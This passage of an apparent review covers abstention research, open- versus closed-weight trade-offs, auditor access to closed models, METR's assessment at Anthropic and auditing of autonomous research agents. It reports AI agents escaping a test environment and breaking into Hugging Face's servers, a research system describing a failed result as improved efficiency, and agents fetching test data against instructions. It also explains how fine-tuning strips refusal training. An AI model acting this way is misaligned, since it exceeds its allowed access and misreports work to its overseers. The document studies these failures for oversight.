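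With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers used a linear probe to read the model's confidence from its activations. They did not test whether confidence stated in the answer, which is all an API user would see, works as well.

### Steering a model towards abstention

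A researcher with access to a model's activations can also change how often it abstains, without further training. Itai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. They looked at three reasons to abstain: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would be harmful.

For each reason to abstain, they wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed as little as possible. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" before "film" removes the ambiguity. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one. The vector was the average activation at the last token of the questions that call for abstention, minus the average for the others.

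They scaled this vector to a length of 16 and added it to the activations to encourage abstention, or subtracted it to discourage abstention. They tested this at each layer on 128 new pairs for each reason.

In the middle layers, adding the vector raised the abstention rate for ambiguous questions and missing knowledge. The model already declined every harmful request, so that rate could not rise. Subtracting the vector lowered the abstention rate in all three cases. Random vectors had no such effect, and vectors from less closely matched questions had a weaker one. In one example, the unsteered model gave 1940 as the date of a bill that was not properly identified in the question. With steering, it asked which bill the user meant.

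Adding the vector also raised the over-abstention rate for all three reasons, so steering partly makes a model more reluctant to answer anything. Itai and colleagues measured only whether the model abstained, not whether its remaining answers were correct, so it is unclear whether steering removes more errors than correct answers. They tested only two small models, on questions built the same way as those used to produce the vectors.

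The three vectors partly overlap. Their cosine similarities were between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. These values are low, but higher than the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions among Qwen's 2,560 activations. Because of this overlap, steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might also make it fabricate more facts. When the researchers subtracted the vector for harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a film role it had previously said it did not recall.

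### Closed models that abstain well

Providers can train closed models to abstain, and some have evidently succeeded. People who care about abstention therefore don't have to choose an open-weight model, though they need the weights to train or steer a model themselves. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). It measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer.

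The rates for leading closed models vary widely. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A researcher who wants a model that seldom guesses could use Argon without training anything.

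A low rate does not show that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and unnecessary abstentions lower the rate as much as justified ones. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a net score that takes knowledge into account, giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. It leads because it knows a great deal, although it guesses often. With a higher penalty for errors, it would lose some of its advantage over more cautious models.

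Users of a closed model have little control over this behaviour. They can discard answers that vary between attempts, give the model instructions or change its effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the current list is 4% at medium effort, lower than its October figure for high effort. But users cannot retrain a closed model, and the provider can change its behaviour between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the rate at maximum effort from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. That was an improvement, but anyone who had set a threshold for the old model would have had to measure it again.

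Targeted training can also bring a small open-weight model close to the level of closed ones. Pan and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter Llama with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, all now superseded. On questions with no known answer, the Llama did slightly better than all three, though it beat Claude only by making one fewer unnecessary abstention. On questions whose answers had recently changed, it abstained better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 but gave far fewer correct answers than any of the closed models.

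Size and reasoning ability did not guarantee good abstention in earlier models either. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same abstention rate, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B was among the best models, along with the closed GPT-4o. Fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average in the two models they compared with the versions before fine-tuning. These models sometimes gave a definite answer even when their chain of thought contained doubts. A carefully written system prompt improved abstention, and this method also works on closed models. The specific results are out of date, but researchers still cannot assume that a more capable model will abstain better.

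### When the prompt causes the abstention

A model may also abstain because of how a question is asked. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems whose answer was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. Labelling the option "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

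Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and asked the models the problems they had declined, and the models got about 66% right. Their conclusion that the models could answer but chose not to is too strong, because guessing between true and false gives 50%. If the models solved some problems and guessed the rest, they solved only about a third. And under a rule with c = 3, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain. Still, some of the abstentions were clearly mistakes, because in 40.6% of these cases the model's written reasoning had reached the correct answer before it chose "Unknown".

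Open models helped researchers find the cause. Ling and colleagues applied the logit lens to versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training and found that the extra option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the later layers. The effect was largest in the version trained on example instructions and answers. In the open-weight Gemma 4 family, larger instruction-tuned models abstained less.

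Only the provider could trace the effect this way in a closed model, but anyone can test for it by asking the declined questions again without the extra option. This test is worth running before one AI agent passes an "unknown" to another, because the second agent may take it as a finding that the question has no answer. The models in the study made the same mistake about their own abstentions. Every problem had an answer, but when the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the problem rather than the models' own limits at least 94.6% of the time.

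## What open weights cost, and auditor access without release

Exact re-runs, steering and most kinds of fine-tuning require a model that researchers can download. These models usually perform somewhat worse than closed ones, and the largest need expensive hardware. Publishing the weights of a very capable model can also put people at risk, which is one reason companies give for keeping their best models closed. Some of those companies now let selected auditors examine a closed model or the company's records about it.

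### A few months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the performance gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For a given open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, at 368.

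This lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and neither it nor Fable 5.1 changed in the next 29 days. Lags at launch are therefore easier to compare. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

Other methods give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so it grows by a factor of about 1.74 in 4.4 months (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model succeeds half the time on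 tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open-weight model does so on tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also cites an index from the research group Epoch AI that puts the average gap at about four months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The estimates of three and four months do not really differ, given how much the figure depends on the day of measurement. It is less clear whether the gap is still closing. In Mozilla's data, the task length of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would catch up in less than a year. Raschka's launch figures show no such trend.

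The average also hides large differences between tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. But when models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. For a researcher who needs a model to read long documents, the long-text result is more relevant than the overall lag.

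Raschka points out that all these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. If a company used a model internally for two months before launching it, an open-weight model that matched it three months after the launch would be five months behind. This makes little difference to researchers, who cannot use the unreleased models either. It matters more to people who use the lag to estimate how long a society has to prepare between when an ability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it.

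### The hardware for the largest models

Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses only 55 billion of them for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, are needed just to hold the weights. The prices assume about $25,000 per H100, as in the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, and that the processors are bought in full sets of eight. They do not include the servers.

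| Precision | Size of the weights | H100s needed | Price in sets of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 terabytes | 28 | $800,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.1 terabytes | 14 | $400,000 |
| 4-bit | 0.55 terabytes | 7 | $200,000 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and far more for fine-tuning. The 4-bit version needs the least memory, but quantization makes it a slightly different model.

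A small laboratory can lose more performance to hardware limits than to choosing an open model. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on another index from Artificial Analysis. The best model that fits on a single server was ten points behind the top model, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points behind. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a problem with open models, more than named any other problem.

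### A release that nobody can recall

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out the risks that open weights pose to other people. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules that allow them, but the framework does not play down the drawbacks. It covers only models close to the frontier.

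The main difference between open and closed models is that releasing weights is permanent. A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has released, because other people keep their copies. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, block certain users or shut the model down. After an open release, the developer can only warn people, ask hosting sites to remove the files and help potential victims prepare.

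Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can fine-tune a model can undo this training with a small number of examples. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless data for an unrelated purpose can also undo it by accident. Some developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but the methods mostly hide it, and researchers have defeated some of the best by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A filter that runs alongside the model gives even less protection, since a user can leave it out.

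The most durable defence that Tse and colleagues describe is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning much better, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, because a user can supply the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it.

Few groups have the hardware and skill to fine-tune the largest models, but if even one of them strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the result, people with far less expertise can run it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release, using fine-tuning and any other method an outsider might try, and to judge the model by the most dangerous version they can produce.

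The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see how people use it. A company that runs a closed model can look for patterns of abuse, suspend accounts and add a hidden mark that identifies output as AI-generated. Someone who runs a downloaded model can avoid all of this. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models even though Meta's licence prohibited it. This privacy also benefits honest users, such as the hospitals mentioned earlier.

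Finally, the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct a flaw for every user at once, as the provider of a closed model can. The developer can publish a better version, but products built on the old one keep the flaw until their own developers update them. When many products use the same model, they can all fail in the same way.

Tse and colleagues leave out the much-discussed danger of people losing control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely than closed release. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

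### What a release adds to what is already there

Tse and colleagues discuss the benefits of open weights before the risks, and group the benefits into four kinds. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools an attacker would use. Researchers can study a model's internals, repeat one another's work and build on it without a large budget. Businesses and public bodies can adapt a model to a neglected language, run it without an internet connection, or keep sensitive data on their own premises. Open weights also spread the power to develop and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries. Some of these benefits also reduce risk, since people who defend computer systems can run a capable model themselves instead of depending on a few suppliers.

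Tse and colleagues recommend weighing these benefits against the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds a year with existing tools, and 1,020 a year after a new model comes out. The release has added 20 frauds, even if criminals used the new model in 500 of the 1,020. A model that only provides what people can already get cheaply and easily adds very little risk.

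On this basis they propose the heaviest scrutiny, including an outside audit, for an open-weight model that is more capable than any closed one. An open-weight model that only matches the best closed models would get standard tests, and one well below them could get a lighter review.

The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on what counts as already available. Ergo's overall score is about the same as Claude Fable 5's, but nobody can impose safeguards like Fable 5's on a downloaded copy of Ergo. How much publishing Ergo added to what was already available therefore depends on how well the safeguards on comparable closed models work in practice, and on whether models with the same overall score are equally good at the particular tasks that worry people.

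Tse and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and fewer controls remain. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with a lighter review for models below the frontier, because if the closed frontier is well past the danger level, a clearly weaker open-weight model may be past it too.

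The baseline also moves with each release, because a published model counts as already available when the next developer makes the same comparison. If ten releases in a row each raise the total risk by 5%, none of them looks important, but together they raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

A developer would use these judgements to place a model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone can have a full open-weight release. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. Z.AI followed something like the yellow-zone approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and released the weights last.

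The framework gives no numerical boundaries between the zones, and Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. This limits what one careful developer can achieve. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can release a model with hardly any testing even though another considers it too dangerous to publish.

### Ways to let auditors in

A staged release still ends with public weights. A company that never intends to publish them can let auditors examine the model on the company's own machines. Casper and colleagues describe how this could work without the weights leaving the company.

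One way to give auditors access without releasing the weights is a research API, which accepts instructions such as "return these activations" or "fine-tune on these examples" as well as ordinary prompts. NDIF's shared service for open-weight models already works much like this, so the basic engineering exists. Another proposal gives auditors a mock model and mock data, which they can examine without restriction. They use these to write tests, which the company then runs on the real model.

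Such an API can leak the weights even if it never returns them directly. A layer of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If an auditor can choose x and see the product Wx, the input (1, 0, 0, …) returns the first column of W, (0, 1, 0, …) returns the second, and so on. If W has 8,192 columns, 8,192 such requests reveal the whole matrix. But a small sample of actual weights would be of little use to a thief. Casper and colleagues therefore think a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they suggest a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

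Auditors can also work at the company's offices, on computers it controls. This allows more flexible tests with less danger of a leak. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, could add evidence that the audited model is the one customers use.

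Contracts and professional rules would govern how auditors handle what they learn. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements, common standards and laws against conflicts of interest. Companies worry that auditors will pass secrets to competitors, but a company's own employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

### When the law can demand access

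All of these arrangements are voluntary unless a law requires them, and Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit access when they are not obliged to give it. The European Union's AI Act requires access in some cases. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

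The Commission may ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not make clear whether "technical means" covers weights, activations or fine-tuning, none of which it mentions. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose such fines from August 2026.

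A Code of Practice helps developers comply with the Act. Under the Code, according to Tse and colleagues, developers of the riskiest models, open or closed, should test the models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Anyone who significantly changes an open-weight model's abilities or risks takes on a developer's legal duties for the new version.

The regulator's powers would give an inspector access to the evidence but would not make it public, because the Act also requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. The table compares this route with the others.

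| | Research API | Work at the company | Inspection under the AI Act | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Company | Company | Commission | Auditors choose themselves |
| What they can examine | Whatever the API allows | Model, data, records and staff, as far as the company agrees | Documents and the model, as far as the law requires | The model, but none of the company's records |
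| What they can publish | Depends on the contract | Often subject to redaction | Conclusions without trade secrets | Everything |
| Who can repeat the work | Others the company admits | Others the company admits | Other appointed experts | Anyone with the hardware |

### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of the second route. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal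 AI Tools* (2026).

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing inspectors in large banks. The comparison is generous, since bank inspectors have legal authority and METR is there by invitation. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto a publication, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customers' data and details of its models' architecture.

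By then METR was well into a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had much broader redaction rights, which covered any information that was not already public. METR could say when Anthropic had used them and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

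*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR therefore had deep outside-the-box access without even black-box access to those models. That access suited the question, because nobody could have learned the speed of a company's research from the weights. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, so companies that hide this text from customers can evidently show it to an auditor.

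### What METR concluded

Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it was 1.4.

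METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and called this judgement very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as weak evidence. The estimate could be true of some tasks without the whole company becoming much faster, because an engineer who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

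Access to internal documents also let METR correct the public record. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is roughly the threshold in its safety policy. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

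When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It considered the evidence in the report itself inadequate. A reader who had only the published summary of the survey could not have found the error.

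### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR published a list of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items it could not discuss include important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of Anthropic's bottlenecks and forecasts.

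Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument has some force, because if AI research is already accelerating worryingly, a public account of how one company did it could make the problem worse. But the company that benefits from secrecy also chose the redactions, and readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or only the business. METR wrote that it had to rely on the company's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

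METR disclosed pressures that could influence that judgement. Its criticism of redactions might affect whether companies give it access in future. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

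### A dispute over talking to evaluators

Auditors who work inside a company also depend on its staff. Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how safe it is for employees to do so.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 9 October the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers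 had done.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also wrote that they fear the company's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

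Nobody outside the company can tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs some limits on what its staff share with outsiders, even invited ones. But if employees do not know what those limits are, the careful ones will tell an auditor less, and the auditor may never learn what they left out.

### What nobody else can repeat

The most serious weakness of METR's assessment is that no one else can repeat it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had to rely on the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from that version and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

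Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenged METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

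If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its compute, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, only 55% of that increase comes from labour, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is separate from training compute.

The disagreement matters for policy because Tadepalli's answer supports laws that restrict computing for research. The most direct way to settle it would be to compare how much computing Anthropic's researchers used each month with what they achieved. An outsider can improve the equation but needs the company's records to test it. By contrast, anyone could retest AuditBench's steering results on the same models.

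If a second evaluator with the same access examined the same records separately and reached the same conclusion, readers would have less need to trust either evaluator. The company being evaluated would still choose both, though, unless a regulator did. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told a reporter that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

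Evidence that would help competitors in 2026 may be of little use to them in 2028, so a company could promise to publish the redacted parts after a fixed period. A developer could also release a closed model's weights once open-weight models had matched the model in the abilities that matter for safety. The release would then add little risk, and outsiders could repeat earlier audits of that model. They still could not repeat METR's study of Anthropic from the weights, because that study relied on the company's records and what its staff said.

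## Checking and governing autonomous research systems

METR studied how much AI speeds up the research of a company's staff. An autonomous research system instead uses AI agents to carry out much of a project, from hypothesis to written result, with little human direction. It combines a closed- or open-weight language model with ordinary software that lets the agents search the literature, run code and store files. Someone checking the result could ask for the model or the stored files, but the files are more useful for most purposes.

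### From hypothesis to paper

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that most autonomous research systems share. A planning agent breaks a broad goal into smaller tasks. Other agents write and run code, read the error messages and try again. A writing agent turns the results into a paper, and a reviewing agent criticizes the draft. The reviewer often works from the same records as the writer, so it can confirm that the paper is consistent and still miss a mistake in the original plan.

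In one project, The AI Scientist, an early system from Sakana, aimed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computation, and the system still described the result in its paper as improved training efficiency. Anyone with the original goal and the measurements could have spotted the error without access to the model.

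The table divides a project into five links and shows which questions an outsider can answer from saved files.

| Link | Saved files are enough | The model or its training data is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Is it testable? Do earlier papers contain it? | Would the model propose it again? Did it come from the training data? |
| Code | Does it run, and does it do what the paper describes? | How often does the model write faulty code? |
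| Experiment | Do the same code, data and seeds give the same measurements? | Would the model repeat any measurements it made itself? |
| Analysis | Do the figures follow from the data? Do other reasonable methods agree? | How often would the model draw a different conclusion? |
| Paper | Does the evidence support each statement and citation? | Almost nothing |

Most questions in the right-hand column are about the system and have little bearing on the discovery. If a paper links a gene to a disease, readers can test the link without knowing how often the model would find it again. But if the paper claims that the system finds such links reliably, how often it does so is the main question, and that is hard to answer once a closed model changes or disappears. Questions about the system also bear on the discovery when the model makes the measurements. If a closed model graded 10,000 essays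 for a study, others can recalculate the average from the saved grades but may be unable to regrade the essays with the same model.

The files needed to reproduce a run are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 working systems, most built for research on AI itself. Twenty had publicly available code, but only nine had publicly available random seeds or execution traces (logs of what the agents did). Without a trace, a reader cannot tell whether a paper reports the only experiment or the best of fifty. The papers described a method of checking that ideas were new for only nine systems, though two readers coding the same papers agreed less about this than about what had been released.

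### Making claims cheap to check

A system that writes a report in minutes can produce errors faster than people can find them. Rasheed and colleagues therefore want every important claim to link to the specific evidence for it, and checking to take little enough effort that people can do it for large numbers of reports. Verifying a report has to take far less effort than generating it. Checking a report with 50 claims would take 25 hours if a reader needed half an hour to trace each one, but 100 minutes if each claim linked to the right row of the right table and took two minutes to check.

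Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard with four measures: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. Coverage measures whether claims are linked to evidence, and soundness measures whether that evidence supports them. If a report links 45 of its 50 claims to evidence but only 27 of those links support the claim, it looks well documented although barely half of its claims have real support. Contradiction transparency concerns evidence against a claim, which a fluent summary can easily obscure. Audit effort is the work a check requires. The gap between coverage and soundness matters in practice, since one evaluation that Rasheed and colleagues cite found that the citation accuracy of such agents ranged from 40% to 80%.

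Logging everything an agent does doesn't make its claims easy to check. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain. An ordinary trace contains both figures, but the claim is in the text of one model call and the evidence is a file path in another. A reviewer may have to read hundreds of entries to connect them.

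In the format Yin and colleagues propose, the claim is a separate record that points to the experiment log and the exact value the agent used. It also includes the verdict of the person or program that checked it, here "unsupported". A reviewer can then list every unsupported claim in the final draft. The log is append-only, so a corrected claim or an abandoned experiment stays visible.

One proposal is that journals, benchmark designers and toolmakers adopt at least five rules. Every important object, such as a table or a version of the code, should have a permanent identifier. A log should show how each object came from earlier ones. Each score should be linked to the object it measures, and each claim to its evidence. The log should also include human instructions and decisions about what to keep or reject.

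A group that uses a closed model can follow all five rules, because its own software creates the records. The full chain of thought is the main thing it cannot save, because the providers withhold it.

### Searching for planted errors

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much the organization of a research system's records matters. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that works in rounds. Before each round, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. The agents then investigate it, and the software saves every query, result and version of the code. An audit agent that takes no part in the research can search these records, answer the scientist's questions and re-run analyses.

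For the experiment, DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent had each built a program that classifies variable stars from their changing brightness. Kosmos, like DiscoveryAgent, runs whole research projects, while the coding agent kept working towards a fixed goal. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections. An auditor, running on one of three OpenAI models, then had to find the altered claims.

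The score was F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + altered claims)

An auditor that flags 25 claims and is right about 20 of them scores 40/50, or 0.8. With the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditor scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records and lower on those of Kosmos and the coding agent. When it saw only the reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor probably flagged very little. This is sensible, because in a report alone an inflated but plausible figure looks the same as a true one.

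Kosmos and the coding agent had also left extensive records containing the evidence the auditor needed. One alteration changed the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because Kosmos's summary of the data referred them to another file for the true figure. Another alteration removed a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors who could have caught this missed it, and the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

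Well-organized records helped weaker auditors most. The two smaller OpenAI models did nearly as well as Sol on DiscoveryAgent's records but fell further behind on the others.

Queen and colleagues built DiscoveryAgent and designed the test, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The test also covers only one kind of error, because each altered claim contradicted the records and an auditor could find it by comparing the two. If the agents had analysed the data wrongly but reported the result faithfully, the claim would have matched the records.

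In a smaller experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted in a paper. Four of them had the paper and its code. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent. The group with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched inserted errors. The other group reported 21, one of which matched. The researchers therefore say that audit agents help scientists find 14 times as many valid errors, but with four people per group the true multiple could be much smaller. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the records and how much from the agent.

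The audit agent also found a real fault in a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. It discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the project to the end of round five, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. They excluded Kosmos from the comparison on this task because it had also retrieved test answers from the internet.

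### A proof anyone can check

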